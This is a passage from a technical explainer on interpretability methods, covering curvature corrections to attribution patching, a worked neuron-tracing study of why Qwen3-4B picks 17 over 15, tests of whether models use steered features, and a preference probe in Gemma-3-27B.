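*What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) recommends taking the gradient at the midpoint of each step, as here. The error then shrinks with 1/T², rather than with 1/T as it does when the gradient is taken at the end of each step. But each component needs its own T backward passes. Moving all components together takes only T passes in total, but the result includes interactions between components, so it no longer estimates the effect of patching one alone.

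### Correcting for curvature

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measure how much the gradient changes along the way. They extend the straight-line estimate by one term of the Taylor expansion, a standard way of approximating a curve near a point:

m(a + δ) − m(a) = g · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how the gradient changes as the activation changes. For a single feature, δᵀHδ is the change in the feature times the change in the projection, with the latter extrapolated from its initial rate of change. In the example, this is 1.5 × (0.04 − 0.2) = −0.24. Adding half of this, −0.12, corrects the estimate from 0.30 to the true value of 0.18. Real models also have a remainder, which grows no faster than the cube of the size of δ if the curvature changes smoothly.

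Their reliability score compares this correction with the original estimate:

reliability score = |δᵀHδ| / (2 |g · δ|)

In the example, the score is 0.24 / 0.60 = 0.4. Despite the name, a high score means the estimate is unreliable. When the score is near 1, the correction is about as large as the estimate and may reverse its sign.

Most of the error comes from how the network responds after the patched component. In three model families, the curvature of the whole path to the output was 2 to 66 times larger than that of the neuron's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated (0.04). Correcting the estimate with the activation function's curvature produced errors above 750%, worse than no correction.

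Zhang and Wang conclude that earlier fixes such as AtP\* are incomplete because they address only local curvature. In their comparison on Pythia-410M, AtP\* reduced the error for attention heads from 4.4% to 2.9%, while their own correction reduced it to 1.0%. But they had to write their own version of AtP\*, and they describe GradDrop as suppressing gradients where a component's activation region changes, whereas the original blocks gradients one layer at a time. The result is therefore weak evidence against the original method.

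A full Hessian would be too large to store, but the correction needs only the Hessian-vector product Hδ. The program computes the gradient, takes its dot product with δ, and differentiates the result, which adds a second backward pass. On three models, the whole calculation took 2.8 to 2.9 times as long as ordinary attribution patching.

If δ is large, a single correction can overshoot. The researcher can then split δ into several equal steps and recompute the gradient and the correction at each one. With K steps, the bound on the remaining error shrinks with 1/K², and the cost is 2K backward passes. Zhang and Wang measured the average error on the five attention heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects:

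| Model and task | No correction | One step | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, completing a name | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, completing a name | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Pythia-410M, completing a name | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, recalling a fact | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B, recalling a fact | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |

The correction worked well on two of the name tasks, but a single step more than doubled the error in Pythia-410M. It barely helped on factual recall in either of the two large models. Integrated gradients did about equally poorly on factual recall in the three smaller models where Zhang and Wang tested it. That method should recover the exact effect with enough steps, so it's unclear where the remaining error comes from.

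### Screen, flag and fix

Zhang and Wang combine the estimate and its correction into a three-step procedure:

1. Screen all components with attribution patching.
2. Flag those with a reliability score above a threshold, such as 0.3.
3. Fix the flagged estimates with the Hessian-vector correction.

One attention head in GPT-2 shows why the flags should also cover components with small estimates. Its true effect on the name task was 0.765, the seventh largest of 144 heads, but its estimate was only 0.174, which ranked 27th, so a shortlist of 20 heads would have missed it. The procedure flagged it because its reliability score was 1.32, and the correction raised its estimate to 0.404 and its rank to 12th.

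The flags also produce many false alarms. On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 40% of components and caught 89% of those whose estimates were off by more than 50%. Only 36% of the flagged components had errors that large.

The procedure saves less computation than it first appears to, because the reliability score already contains δᵀHδ, the only extra quantity that the one-step correction needs. A researcher who has computed the score for every component can correct them all with almost no further computation. Zhang and Wang report 97% of the full benefit with 28% of the computation for GPT-2 on the name task, using a threshold of 0.1. The flags are more useful for choosing which components should get the multi-step correction or an exact patch.

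Zhang and Wang describe one Hessian-vector calculation that covers all the components in a prompt. But when all the changes enter the calculation together, each component's correction also includes its interactions with the others, which are absent when the researcher patches that component alone. A separate calculation for each feature would avoid this, but the amount of computation would again grow with the number of features.

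*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) uses exact patches of some components to correct the estimates for the rest. On a single prompt, the errors of many components tend to have the same sign, so the method patches a small sample of components, takes the median error, and adds it to the estimates of all components it has not patched. The remaining exact measurements go to the components with the largest estimates. With 256 exact measurements per layer in Gemma-2-9B, the method reduced the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same time to patch only the components with the largest estimates. It was also more accurate than the Hessian-based corrections at the settings tested.

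The sample has to include components with small estimates. When the researchers took the median error from the largest estimates instead, the correction increased the average error in eight of nine settings. Adding the same number to the estimate for every unpatched component leaves the signed order of those estimates unchanged, so the method improves the accuracy of their sizes more than their ranking. Both approaches already found nearly all of the ten largest effects.

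### What remains untested for sparse-autoencoder features

Attribution patching on sparse-autoencoder features predates these corrections. Zhang and Wang cite its use in sparse feature circuits, which are built from such features, and in later large-scale circuit tracing. Their test of the correction on features is small, covering about 2,500 features in each of two layers of GPT-2 Small on the name task. The uncorrected estimates were already very accurate, with correlations of at least 0.9996 with the exact effects. The correction reduced the average error by 81% in one layer and 86% in the other.

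The estimates may be highly accurate partly because a single feature usually changes an activation much less than a full patch does. Halving δ halves the straight-line estimate but cuts the quadratic error to a quarter. A correlation over thousands of features can still be high when the estimates for weak features have large relative errors, and those features may be enough to decide a near-tied choice.

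Zhang and Wang do not establish how much error the autoencoder's encoder adds. The encoder computes feature activations from the model's activation and sets many of them to exactly zero. If a patch in an early layer would switch on a feature in a later one, the gradient at the starting point can be zero, and the estimate will then miss the connection. Zhang and Wang also leave larger models to future work, as Zhang, Zheng and Wang do for sparse features in general.

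None of these studies selected near-tied prompts, so a researcher who studies such prompts should patch every shortlisted feature exactly, along with a random sample of the remaining active features. If the sample contains effects as large as those on the shortlist, the screening has missed features that matter.

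## A worked case: why a model says 17 rather than 15

Huang and Liu's number study, a preprint of November 2026, is the fullest example of these methods applied to a close choice. The researchers start with a shortlist of neurons, pick one, and follow its influence through the network to the last digit of the answer. Some of the early experiments cover three related Qwen models, but the detailed pathway comes only from Qwen3-4B.

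The model has to name a number between 1 and 30, so a change from 17 to 15 is a change in preference, not a mistake. Qwen3-4B writes numbers digit by digit and chooses between 17 and 15 only at the second digit. Researchers can therefore alter something before the answer begins and see how that affects a later token.

### Finding the neuron

Qwen3-4B has 36 layers of 9,728 MLP neurons each, about 350,000 in total, according to Qwen's configuration file. Huang and Liu searched these neurons using contrast pairs that differed only in the requested range. They scored every neuron with a gradient-based estimate and with perturbation probing, an existing method that needs two passes per prompt. They then combined the top twenty neurons by each score and cut the list to twenty. Neuron 8172 in layer 29 (counting from 0) ranked first by the gradient score but 31st by perturbation probing, so perturbation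 probing alone would have missed it.

Next, Huang and Liu set each candidate neuron's activation to zero in prompts that asked for a number between 1 and 40, and chose the neuron that raised the probability of 17 the most, which was neuron 8172. They had already seen its effect in exploratory tests, so this screen compared a known candidate with alternatives and did not discover it independently.

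When the researchers held the neuron at zero, the share of replies answering 17 rose from 4% to 90% on new wordings of the request. The same intervention barely affected most of 571 arithmetic problems with answers between 1 and 30. The probability of the correct answer changed by 0.007 on average, although it changed by 0.62 on one problem, and many of the most sensitive problems were equations on which the model was nearly tied between answers. The intervention also failed one of the study's checks, because it changed an answer from 13 to 5 in the range 1 to 20, where it should have had no effect.

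Zeroing this neuron had opposite effects in two sets of requests, so calling it a neuron for 17 would be a mistake. In all twelve requests for a number up to 40, zeroing it raised the margin of 17 over 15, by a median of 1.46 nats. In the twelve matching requests for a number up to 30, zeroing it lowered the margin every time, by a median of 1.47 nats. The text before the answer and the size of the change in activation also differed between the two ranges, so the range may not be the only reason for the reversal.

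### A prediction and a control

Huang and Liu next tested a much smaller change. They added about 1.82 to the neuron's activation, a quarter of the typical difference in its activation between requests for a number up to 30 and requests for one up to 35. In the prompt they later studied most closely, this raised the activation from −9.86 to −8.04.

Before running the test, they recorded their predictions that raising neuron 8172 would favor 17 over 23 and lowering it would do the opposite. They predicted the reverse pattern for a neuron in layer 34. Two neurons, two directions and 18 wordings gave 72 predictions. In 70 cases, the margin moved more than 0.05 nat in the predicted direction. In the other two, it moved less than 0.05 nat.

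This is good evidence that each neuron's effect has a consistent direction on such prompts, but the 72 results are not independent. All the prompts are variations on one short request, and Huang and Liu had already used 12 of the 18 wordings when they chose the neurons.

As a control, they picked one other neuron at random from each target neuron's layer and scaled its change to add a vector of the same length to the residual stream. Raising neuron 8172 lowered the margin of 17 over 15 by 0.284 nat on average, whereas raising its control neuron increased it in all 18 prompts, by 0.074 nat on average. The direction of the added vector therefore matters as well as its length. But with only one control neuron, they can't tell how unusual neuron 8172 is among the thousands in its layer.

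### The prompt where the answer changed

Huang and Liu then looked through the measured probabilities for any intervention that had changed the most probable answer, and found only one. Raising neuron 8172 changed the answer from 17 to 15 when the prompt was "Pick one integer in the inclusive interval [1, 30]."

This prompt was only 0.390 nat from a tie. The next closest was 3.0 nats from one, and the median was 19.8 nats. The researchers chose this prompt because it flipped, so it can't show how often flips happen.

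They then varied the size of the edit on this prompt. The margin fell gradually as the edit grew, but the reply stayed at 17 up to 87.5% of the original size and was 15 at the original size and above. Editing the control neuron left the reply at 17 at every size.

Huang and Liu tested whether the other 17 prompts could have predicted the flip. They took the median change in each number's log-probability across those prompts and applied it to this one. The estimate removed 89% of the error, measured by KL divergence, that comes from assuming no change. But it still got the top answer wrong, leaving 17 ahead of 15 by 0.110 nat, whereas the real edit put 15 ahead by 0.030 nat.

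### Gaining on 23 while losing to 15

The prediction that raising the neuron would help 17 against 23 also held on this prompt, even though 17 lost its lead:

| Answer | Probability without the edit | Probability with the edit | After ÷ before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 59.6% | 49.2% | 0.83 |
| 15 | 40.4% | 50.7% | 1.26 |
| 23 | 0.000018% | 0.000010% | 0.55 |

The probability of 17 fell by 17%, but that of 23 fell by 45%, so the log-odds of 17 over 23 rose by 0.403 nat. The probability of 15 rose enough to make it more likely than 17.

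The edit made a first digit of 2 less likely relative to a first digit of 1, which made 23 less likely. It also shifted probability from 17 to 15 among the numbers that begin with 1. The first effect was larger in nats, but it moved little probability because numbers beginning with 2 already had almost none. A researcher who measured only 17 against 23 would have concluded that the edit strengthens the preference for 17, even though it stops the model from outputting 17 on this prompt.

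### Following the edit past the first digit

Huang and Liu applied the edit at the last position before the answer and switched it off before the model processed the "1". The edit can therefore affect the second digit only through what the model stored at the earlier position.

Each position has a key, which affects how much attention the position gets, and a value, the vector that supplies the information a head moves forward. The software caches both so it doesn't have to recompute them for every new token. Layer 29 computes its keys and values before its MLP runs, so an edit to that MLP can change the cache only in layers 30 to 35.

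After the "1", the margin of 7 over 5 was 0.390 nat in the unedited run and −0.030 nat in the edited run, a drop of 0.420 nat. Swapping all the affected keys and values between the two runs swapped their results exactly. Nothing else differed between the runs, so this only confirms that the software worked. When the keys and values were swapped two layers at a time, layers 32 and 33 accounted for about 68% of the change in each direction, more than layers 30 and 31 or layers 34 and 35.

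In layers 32 and 33, the values alone produced about 54% of the original movement and the keys alone about 14%. The edit therefore mainly changed the information the heads moved forward, though it also affected where they attended. Huang and Liu had decided in advance to call the values dominant only if they produced at least 80% of the joint effect in both directions, and the values narrowly missed that.

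As in the gift example, margin shifts of similar size had different effects on the answer. Inserting the edited keys and values for layers 32 and 33 into the unedited run lowered the margin from 0.390 to 0.104 nat, so the model still answered 17. Inserting the unedited keys and values for those layers into the edited run raised the margin from −0.030 to 0.257 nat and restored 17. Any one of the three pairs of layers could restore 17, but none could produce 15 alone. The edited run was only 0.030 nat from a tie, so even a small shift could reverse its answer.

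### One head and the other 31

Attention heads use the altered values when the model processes the "1". To find out which heads matter, Huang and Liu repeated the edited run with the values in layers 32 and 33 taken from the unedited run. They then copied the outputs of selected heads from this hybrid run into the edited run, which removed the part of the edit's effect that reached those heads through the values.

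Layer 33 contributed more than layer 32, and a preliminary calculation pointed to head 26 in layer 33. Copying this head's output raised the margin by 0.153 nat and restored 17. This was 82% of the effect of copying all 32 heads in the layer, but only 36% of the original 0.420-nat change, so much of the edit's effect did not pass through this head. The percentages for the cached layers and the head come from different comparisons, so their product is not the share of the effect that passes through the whole pathway.

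Copying the other 31 heads together raised the margin by only 0.034 nat but also restored 17. Head 26 and the other 31 heads therefore look equally important if we count only flips, even though head 26 moved the margin 4.5 times as much.

The comparison with a control head is weak. Copying head 0 moved the margin by less than 0.0001 nat, but its output differed between the two runs by only 4.4% as much as head 26's did, so there was little difference to copy. Head 26 also shares its keys and values with three other heads, since Qwen's model card lists 32 heads per layer but only eight sets of keys and values. Some of those three heads changed too, and Huang and Liu did not test all of them separately. The results show that head 26 contributes a lot to this change, but not that it is the only head that could.

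### Why two similar changes end differently

Copying head 26 changed the attention output of layer 33 by a vector of length 1.739, and copying the other 31 heads changed it by a vector of length 1.733. The vectors' direct contributions to the margin were also similar, at 0.022 and 0.023 nat. But the final effects were 0.153 and 0.034 nat, so something after layer 33 must have affected the two changes differently.

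Only layers 34 and 35 come after it. Huang and Liu repeated both copies with the MLP outputs of these two layers fixed at their values from the edited run before any copying. This kept the MLPs' ordinary contributions but prevented them from responding to the copied heads. The difference between the two effects fell from 0.119 to 0.0025 nat, so almost all of it came from the MLPs' responses.

They also calculated what would happen if only one MLP were unable to respond:

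| MLP held fixed | Effect of head 26 (nats) | Effect of the other 31 heads (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.153 | 0.034 |
| Layer 34 only | 0.088 | 0.062 |
| Layer 35 only | 0.069 | 0.010 |
| Both | 0.033 | 0.031 |

When layer 34's MLP was free to respond, it strengthened the effect of head 26 but weakened that of the other heads. On a second prompt, its response strengthened the effect of the 31 heads when layer 35 could also respond, and weakened it when layer 35 could not. Whether this MLP supports or opposes 17 therefore depends on what else is happening in the network. The researchers have no generated answers for the two middle rows because those rows come from saved activations, not new runs.

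The same thing happened at the first digit. In two requests for a number up to 40, zeroing neuron 8172 changed the reply from 23 to 17. Losing the neuron's own output accounted for about 7% of the change in the margin between 2 and 1 as the first digit, and changes in the MLPs of layers 32 to 35 accounted for about 87%.

With both MLPs held fixed, the model still answered 17 after either copy, but its margins were only 0.003 and 0.0009 nat. Answers this close to a tie may change on a different computer. When Ansari ran the same models on two machines with different 16-bit number formats, greedy decoding gave the same number in 117 of 125 conditions, and the mismatches came from near-ties. Huang and Liu got identical answers when they repeated their 32-bit runs on their own system. The gap between the two effects shrank by much more than any rounding error they found, so that reduction is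 safer evidence than the answers.

### New wordings

Before testing the later MLPs, Huang and Liu checked the pathway on a new prompt, "Select a single integer from 1 through 30, inclusive." They kept the same neuron and head but made the edit 5% stronger. The margin of 7 over 5 fell from 10.93 to 10.57 nats. This 0.36-nat drop was close to the 0.42 on the original prompt, but it was only 3.3% of the starting margin, and the answer stayed at 17. Head 26 carried about 28% of the drop, compared with 36% before.

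Holding the later MLPs fixed had a less consistent effect. On the original prompt, it almost eliminated the difference between head 26 and the other heads. On the new prompt, it left the other heads with a slightly larger effect than head 26.

A broader check used twelve new wordings of the prompt. A wording qualified if the model finished an answer of 17 in a suitable format and began it with "1" both with and without the edit, and if the edit stayed within a size limit. Only one wording qualified. Of the others, five produced 15, one each produced 23, 25 and 5, and three did not complete a choice within 80 tokens. On the wording that qualified, holding the later MLPs fixed reduced the difference between head 26 and the other heads from 0.147 to 0.010 nat, much as on the original prompt. The edit again left the answer at 17.

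Only one of the twelve wordings passed the entry rules. The researchers never tried the intervention on the other eleven, so one in twelve is not the mechanism's success rate. The rules were also stricter than necessary. A prompt that produces 15 still involves a choice between 7 and 5 after the "1", so the five prompts that gave 15 could have been informative too.

The screen also shows how much the preference depends on the wording, and even the formatting around a fixed question can matter. Qwen3-4B can write out its reasoning before it answers, and inserting an empty reasoning block is one way to switch this off. Across six questions with the same opening words for the answer, adding the empty block raised the average probability of 17 from 28% to 85%. An explanation of why the model says 17 therefore has to specify the exact format as well as the question.

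### What the neuron does at its natural values

So far, the researchers had imposed a change and followed its consequences. They also tested whether neuron 8172 explains differences that arise without any edit, such as when one prompt simply asks for a number and another asks for a random one. They copied the neuron's value from one prompt into the other and measured how far the answer probabilities moved towards those of the donor:

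progress = 1 − (sum of patched-to-donor differences) / (sum of recipient-to-donor differences)

Each difference is a Jensen–Shannon divergence, a bounded measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Progress is 1 if the patch reproduces the donor's probabilities, 0 if it leaves the model's probabilities no closer to the donor's, and negative if it moves them further away.

On ten templates, copying the single neuron gave a progress of −0.06 in Qwen3-4B. In Qwen3-8B, copying the corresponding neuron the researchers had selected gave −0.04. Copying the whole residual stream at layer 29 on the same pairs gave 0.42 in Qwen3-4B and 0.35 in Qwen3-8B. So the information that distinguishes the two instructions was partly present at that layer, but the selected neurons did not carry it.

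A patch can have an effect and still score near zero. In an example from Huang and Liu with two possible answers, a patch moves the log-odds from −16 to −4, and the donor's value is 8. The patch covers half the distance in nats but scores only 0.065, because the first answer remains very unlikely. Effects in opposite directions can also cancel out in an average. In another set of prompts, which compared an ordinary request with one for equal probabilities, average progress was between 0.001 and 0.017 across the three models. But 7% to 13% of the individual swaps shifted more than a tenth of the total probability between answers, some towards the donor and some away from it. Sixteen control neurons also had small average effects, so weak transfer was not unique to neuron 8172.

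The neuron carried even less of the effect of an earlier number in the conversation. Changing that number in Qwen3-4B shifted the neuron's activation by 4.9 units, more than twice the size of the edit that produced 15, but copying the activation across gave a progress of only 0.0007. In a separate test with the first digit fixed, copying the cached keys and values of the earlier number gave scores of 0.75 and 0.90. These scores aren't directly comparable with the neuron's result because that test used different prompts and a different measure of the answer, but they suggest that the model mostly uses the keys and values cached at the earlier number.

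Zeroing the neuron gives a rough estimate of how much it supports 17 over 15 in ordinary requests for a number up to 30. In the twelve original wordings, zeroing it lowered 17's lead by between 0.7 and 2.3 nats. That lead was at least 3 nats in every prompt to begin with, so 17 stayed ahead. Most of the preference must come from elsewhere in the network.

### The origin of the preference

Huang and Liu do not know which earlier components give neuron 8172 its value of −9.86, or why training led the model to prefer 17. Ansari's measurements narrow down when the preference arose. Before instruction tuning, Qwen3-4B gave 15 and 17 almost the same probability, about 6.9% each. After tuning, it gave 17 a probability of 98% when its reply began with "Answer:". The smaller Qwen3-1.7B shifted toward 15 instead. Its base version favored 17, with a probability of 18%, but the tuned version gave 15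 a probability of 99%. Neither study can explain why tuning affected the two models differently.

Huang and Liu say the pathway partly explains a change they imposed, and is not a complete circuit for the natural preference. They do not know whether the hybrid states they created ever occur in ordinary use. They used only English prompts that called for numbers from small ranges. They leave to future work whether other model families, or non-numerical choices, involve similar pathways.

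## Whether the model uses the feature or merely responds to it

In Huang and Liu's number study, editing a neuron could change the model's answer, but copying the neuron's natural values between prompts transferred almost none of the difference in the model's answers. So even if a feature tracks some property of the options and pushing the feature changes the choice, the model may not be choosing by that property, though people commonly argue that it must be.

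In the gift example, suppose the activation along a direction in the residual stream is higher when the prompt mentions water, and increasing it makes the model favor the kayak. The model uses nearness to water to choose only if the activation's ordinary variation, such as the difference between the river and forest prompts, also changes the margin.

### Why steering and ablation can mislead

Steering can push a feature far beyond its natural values. Suppose the water direction ranges from 0 to 15 on ordinary prompts, and a later neuron activates only when the direction reaches 20. Setting the direction to 100 activates the neuron and may flip the choice, even though the neuron doesn't affect choices on ordinary prompts. Researchers often report the size of an edit as a share of the whole activation's length, but one direction usually accounts for only a small part of the activation, so an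 edit of 5% of that length can exceed the direction's entire natural range.

Ablation can cause the opposite mistake by making a feature that the model uses look unimportant. Suppose an attention head contributes 1.0 nat to the kayak's margin. When the researcher removes that contribution, a later head that was contributing nothing adds 0.8 nat, so the margin falls by only 0.2. If the researcher also held the later head at its original output, the margin would fall by the full 1.0 nat. The larger number measures what the first head contributes in an ordinary run, and the smaller one measures how much the choice depends on it. Such compensation by later components is called self-repair, and Che and Li cite earlier ablation studies in which it occurred after attention layers or heads were edited.

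Patching a single direction can also activate a pathway that is dormant in both prompts. Makelov and colleagues named this the subspace-patching illusion. It arises among the neurons of an MLP layer, which usually outnumber the dimensions of the residual stream they write to. Some combinations of neuron activations therefore cancel out in the layer's output.

A toy layer with two neurons shows how the illusion works. The first neuron is 1 in the river prompt and 0 in the forest prompt, but later layers receive nothing from it. The second is 0 in both prompts, but would add 1 nat to the kayak's margin for each unit of activation. A researcher patches the direction that points equally along both neurons, (1, 1)/√2. The river activation (1, 0) has a projection of 1/√2 on this direction, and the forest activation (0, 0) has a projection of 0. Copying the river's projection into the forest run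 adds

(1/√2) × (1, 1)/√2 = (0.5, 0.5)

The second neuron is now at 0.5, so the margin rises by 0.5 nat. The direction tracks the river and patching it shifts the choice, yet this layer contributes nothing to the difference in margin between the two prompts. Copying the whole activation from the river run would leave the margin unchanged, because the second neuron is 0 in that run too.

Almost any direction in an MLP layer can be split into a part that affects the layer's output and a part that doesn't, so having a part with no effect isn't enough to make a direction an illusion. The researcher should therefore patch only the part that affects the output. If the original effect remains, the illusion does not explain it. In the toy layer, the part that affects the output is the second neuron, and patching it alone has no effect because its value is the same in both runs.

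Another useful check is to compare the effect of patching the direction alone with the effect of patching the whole activation, though the direction could have a larger effect for reasons other than the illusion. Wong and colleagues found a larger effect from the direction in Llama when they patched the signal for a correct option, but the rest of the activation also clashed with the recipient's text, which could explain the gap. They patched the residual stream, and Che and Li report that Makelov and colleagues argue the illusion is less likely there.

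### Steering at natural and unnatural values

Che and Li show how much the size of an edit can matter. They tested a published sparse-autoencoder feature in the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B. The feature tends to be more active on names of films, songs, players and cities that the model knows little about. When an unknown name is compared with a known one, the feature is more active on the unknown name about three times in four.

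The published steering method adds a vector about twice as long as the residual stream at every token from the name to the end of the prompt. On 400 questions about unknown names, this raised the share that the model declined to answer from 33% to 79%. That looks like strong evidence that the model uses a name's familiarity to determine whether to answer.

Che and Li then edited only the last token of the name, on 400 new questions. Setting the feature to 15.5, near the top of its natural range, raised the share of declined questions by 1.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.2 to 4.2. Setting it to 117.8, the value that the published steering reaches, raised the share by 12 points. The feature's highest value without any edit was 31.7. The published steering probably had a larger effect than either edit because it also changed the tokens after the name.

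A second feature, which is more active on known names, failed a similar test. Over 500 pairs, the model's accuracy was 11.2 points higher when questions used a common name, such as "Battlefield Play4Free", than when they used a rare alias, such as "BFP4F". Copying the whole residual stream at the name from the common-name prompt into the rare-name prompt recovered 10.6 of those points. Copying only the feature's value changed accuracy by −0.2 points, so this feature did not carry the information present at that position.

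Edits at natural values can still have large effects. When Che and Li set a direction associated with refusing instructions to its average value on refused prompts, refusals rose by 29 points.

### Installation, removal and downstream rescue

Che and Li measure a feature's role with three tests that use values from natural inputs. Installation and removal apply the two directions of activation patching to the values of one or more features. Downstream rescue tests whether the effect of an earlier edit passes through the feature.

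1. Pair a target input, which shows more of the behaviour, with a comparison input, which shows less. Record the behaviour and the feature's value on both. The difference in behaviour is the natural contrast.
2. For installation, run the comparison input with the feature set to its value on the target input.
3. For removal, run the target input with the feature set to its value on the comparison input.
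4. For rescue, edit an earlier layer of the target run so that both the feature and the behaviour change. Leave that edit in place, restore the feature's natural value at a later layer, and measure how much of the behaviour returns.

The scores are

installation = (comparison with target's value − comparison) / (target − comparison)

removal = (target − target with comparison's value) / (target − comparison)

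rescue = (edited and restored − edited) / (target − edited)

Installation tests whether the feature's natural value is sufficient to produce the behaviour. Removal and rescue test whether the model uses the feature, and Che and Li take the larger of the two results as the strength of use. Either test can miss a feature that the model uses, for the same reasons that noising and denoising can.

Che and Li's results for Llama 3.1 8B show how the scores work. They tested a direction that separates known from unknown names, the difference between the average activations for the two groups. They used 400 pairs, each with a question about a known name and the same type of question about an unknown one.

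The model declined 120 of the questions about known names and 299 of those about unknown names, a contrast of 179. Installing the direction's value from the unknown names raised the known-name count from 120 to 280, which is 160/179 of the contrast, or 0.89. Removing the direction lowered the unknown-name count from 299 to 287, which is 12/179, or 0.07. In the rescue test, an edit at an earlier layer lowered the unknown-name count from 299 to 249, and restoring the direction raised it to 262, recovering 13 of the 50 lost, or 0.26.

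Che and Li ran the same tests on a similar direction in Gemma 2 2B and on a set of 147 features in Pythia-70M, a very small model. These features track whether a subject is singular or plural, so they affect whether the model continues "The nurse" with "is" or "are".

| Feature | Installation | Removal | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 147 grammatical features, Pythia-70M | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Known–unknown direction, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
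| Known–unknown direction, Gemma 2 2B | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| Unknown-name feature, Gemma 2 2B | 0.12 | 0.07 | not tested |
| Known-name feature, Gemma 2 2B | 0.05 | 0.20 | not tested |

The grammatical features pass all three tests, which is good evidence that the model uses them. The two single features in Gemma transfer little in either direction, and none of their four effects is clearly different from zero. But with only 148 pairs, the intervals reach as high as 0.39, so these features could account for a modest share of the contrast.

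### What the asymmetry means

Installing Llama's known–unknown direction is almost enough to produce the behaviour by itself, but removing it has little effect. This pattern is expected when either of two components is enough, and Che and Li suggest that later components may compensate for the removal. In Gemma, removing the direction has a large effect and installing it has little, as expected when two components are both necessary.

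The asymmetry may also have a simpler explanation. Che and Li counted declined questions instead of measuring a margin, and, as with flips in the gift example, equal effects in both directions can produce unequal counts when one input starts closer to the threshold. Llama's pattern would appear if the questions about known names started closer to the point where the model declines, and Gemma's would appear if the questions about unknown names did. So the counts can't show whether the asymmetry comes from how components interact or from the distance to the threshold. The grammatical features don't have this problem because Che and Li measured their effect on the difference between two verb logits.

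For a near-tied option pair, the researcher should run the same three tests but report the change in the decision margin in nats, because the tests' own scores are normalised and so are unreliable near a tie. Che and Li ran the tests only when the natural contrast was clearly different from zero.

The result also depends on where the researcher makes the edit. Setting the refusal direction to zero at one layer and token position lowered refusals by 5 points, while removing it at every layer and position lowered them by 45 points on the same prompts. A model may therefore use a feature even if editing it at one site has little effect.

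How the researcher writes a value into the model also matters. Che and Li compared two methods for sparse-autoencoder features. The first adds the decoder directions for the requested change, but because features overlap, the encoder then outputs slightly different values from the ones requested. The second searches for an edit that makes the encoder output the requested values almost exactly.

The second method matched the requested values much more closely but reproduced the behaviour less well. For the grammatical features, installation fell from 0.95 to 0.80 and rescue fell from 0.88 to 0.56, while removal stayed about the same. Later layers read the residual stream, not the encoder's output, so an accurate feature value does not guarantee an accurate activation. The two methods produced the target verb in 229 and 230 of 232 pairs, so a count of flips would not have shown the difference.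 The average error in the margin was 0.60 logits with the first method and 1.48 with the second, and either would be large for a close choice.

Even a perfect score is limited evidence that the model uses the feature. The feature's value may come from a natural input, but its combination with the rest of the recipient's activation may never occur in ordinary use.

### A preference direction in Gemma-3-27B

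In a 2026 study of Google's Gemma-3-27B, a researcher looked for a direction that represents how much the model prefers a task. The model was given two tasks at a time, such as a maths problem and a request for a story, and began whichever one it chose. The researcher used these choices to fit a Thurstonian utility for each of 10,000 tasks, then trained a linear probe to predict a task's utility from the residual stream halfway through the network, at the end of a prompt containing only that task.

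On new tasks, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.86 with the fitted utilities. The probe identified the preferred task in 77% of pairs, compared with about 87% for the fitted utilities themselves, which do not perfectly match the model's choices.

To test whether the direction affects choices, the researcher steered the model on 300 pairs in which it picked each task between 20% and 80% of the time. The edit added the probe's direction at the tokens of one task and subtracted it at the tokens of the other. An edit of 3% of the activation's length moved the probability of choosing the first task by about 17 percentage points. Random directions moved it by −0.8 points on average, with a standard deviation of 2.3.

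For a pair that starts at 50%, a rise of 17 points corresponds to a margin change of about 0.7 nat. The same change would raise a probability of 95% by only 2.5 points, so the result is weak evidence of how often the direction would change a clear preference.

The steering result is good evidence that the direction can influence choices. Whether the model uses it depends partly on how much the direction's value normally differs between tasks, which we can't work out from the 3% figure. An installation test would copy the direction's value from a preferred task to a less preferred one and measure how much of the preference gap closes. A removal test would copy the value the other way. A direction for another property of the tasks, such as topic, would be a stricter control than a random direction.

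### Preference or description?

The probe could predict utilities without detecting any preference. Maths problems have high utilities for Gemma, so a probe that only detected maths would predict utilities fairly well. To test this, the researcher trained the probe on 11 of 12 topics and tested it on the remaining one. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.82 with the actual utilities. A probe trained on the pre-trained version of Gemma reached 0.63, and one trained on sentence embeddings, which represent the meaning of the task text, reached 0.35.

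A commenter objected that the embeddings came from a model with only 22 million parameters, so the comparison understated how much the text alone could explain. The researcher repeated the test with embeddings from a much larger Qwen model and got a result close to the pre-trained Gemma's. The meaning of the task therefore explains much more of the signal than the first comparison suggested.

The instruction-tuned Gemma still did better, but that doesn't prove its activations represent preferences. The probe reads the activation at the end of the prompt, and the researcher acknowledged that later training may simply cause the model to gather information about the task there.

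A better test is to change the model's preferences while keeping the tasks the same. The researcher used system prompts, which are instructions placed before the conversation, to give the model likes and dislikes about subjects such as cheese and gardening. For tasks on those subjects, changes in the probe's prediction correlated at 0.95 with changes in the model's choices. Across all tasks, the correlation was 0.65. A probe that detected only task content could not have predicted these changes. However, the model might represent a match between the instruction and the task without using that representation to choose.

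The probe also transferred to some, but not all, of the characters the model played. It predicted the preferences of an aesthete and a Midwesterner with correlations of 0.73 and 0.74. The correlation fell to 0.38 for a villain and −0.16 for a sadist, whose favorite tasks were harmful requests. The direction is therefore not a general measure of whatever the current character prefers. Training on four characters instead of one raised the average correlation from 0.49 to 0.71, with the same total number of training tasks.

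Steering the model while it plays the sadist could show whether the direction influences the sadist's choices without representing the sadist's preferences. That would be the case if adding the direction still made the model more likely to choose a task.

### Removing race and gender from hiring decisions

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, ran a removal test on hiring decisions. Open models read real résumés, with names that signalled race and gender, and decided whether to interview each candidate. The prompts included an instruction not to discriminate, and in simple settings the gaps between groups were small. When the prompt also described a real company, Mistral Small 24B chose to interview Black candidates 11 percentage points more often than white ones, up from 2 points.

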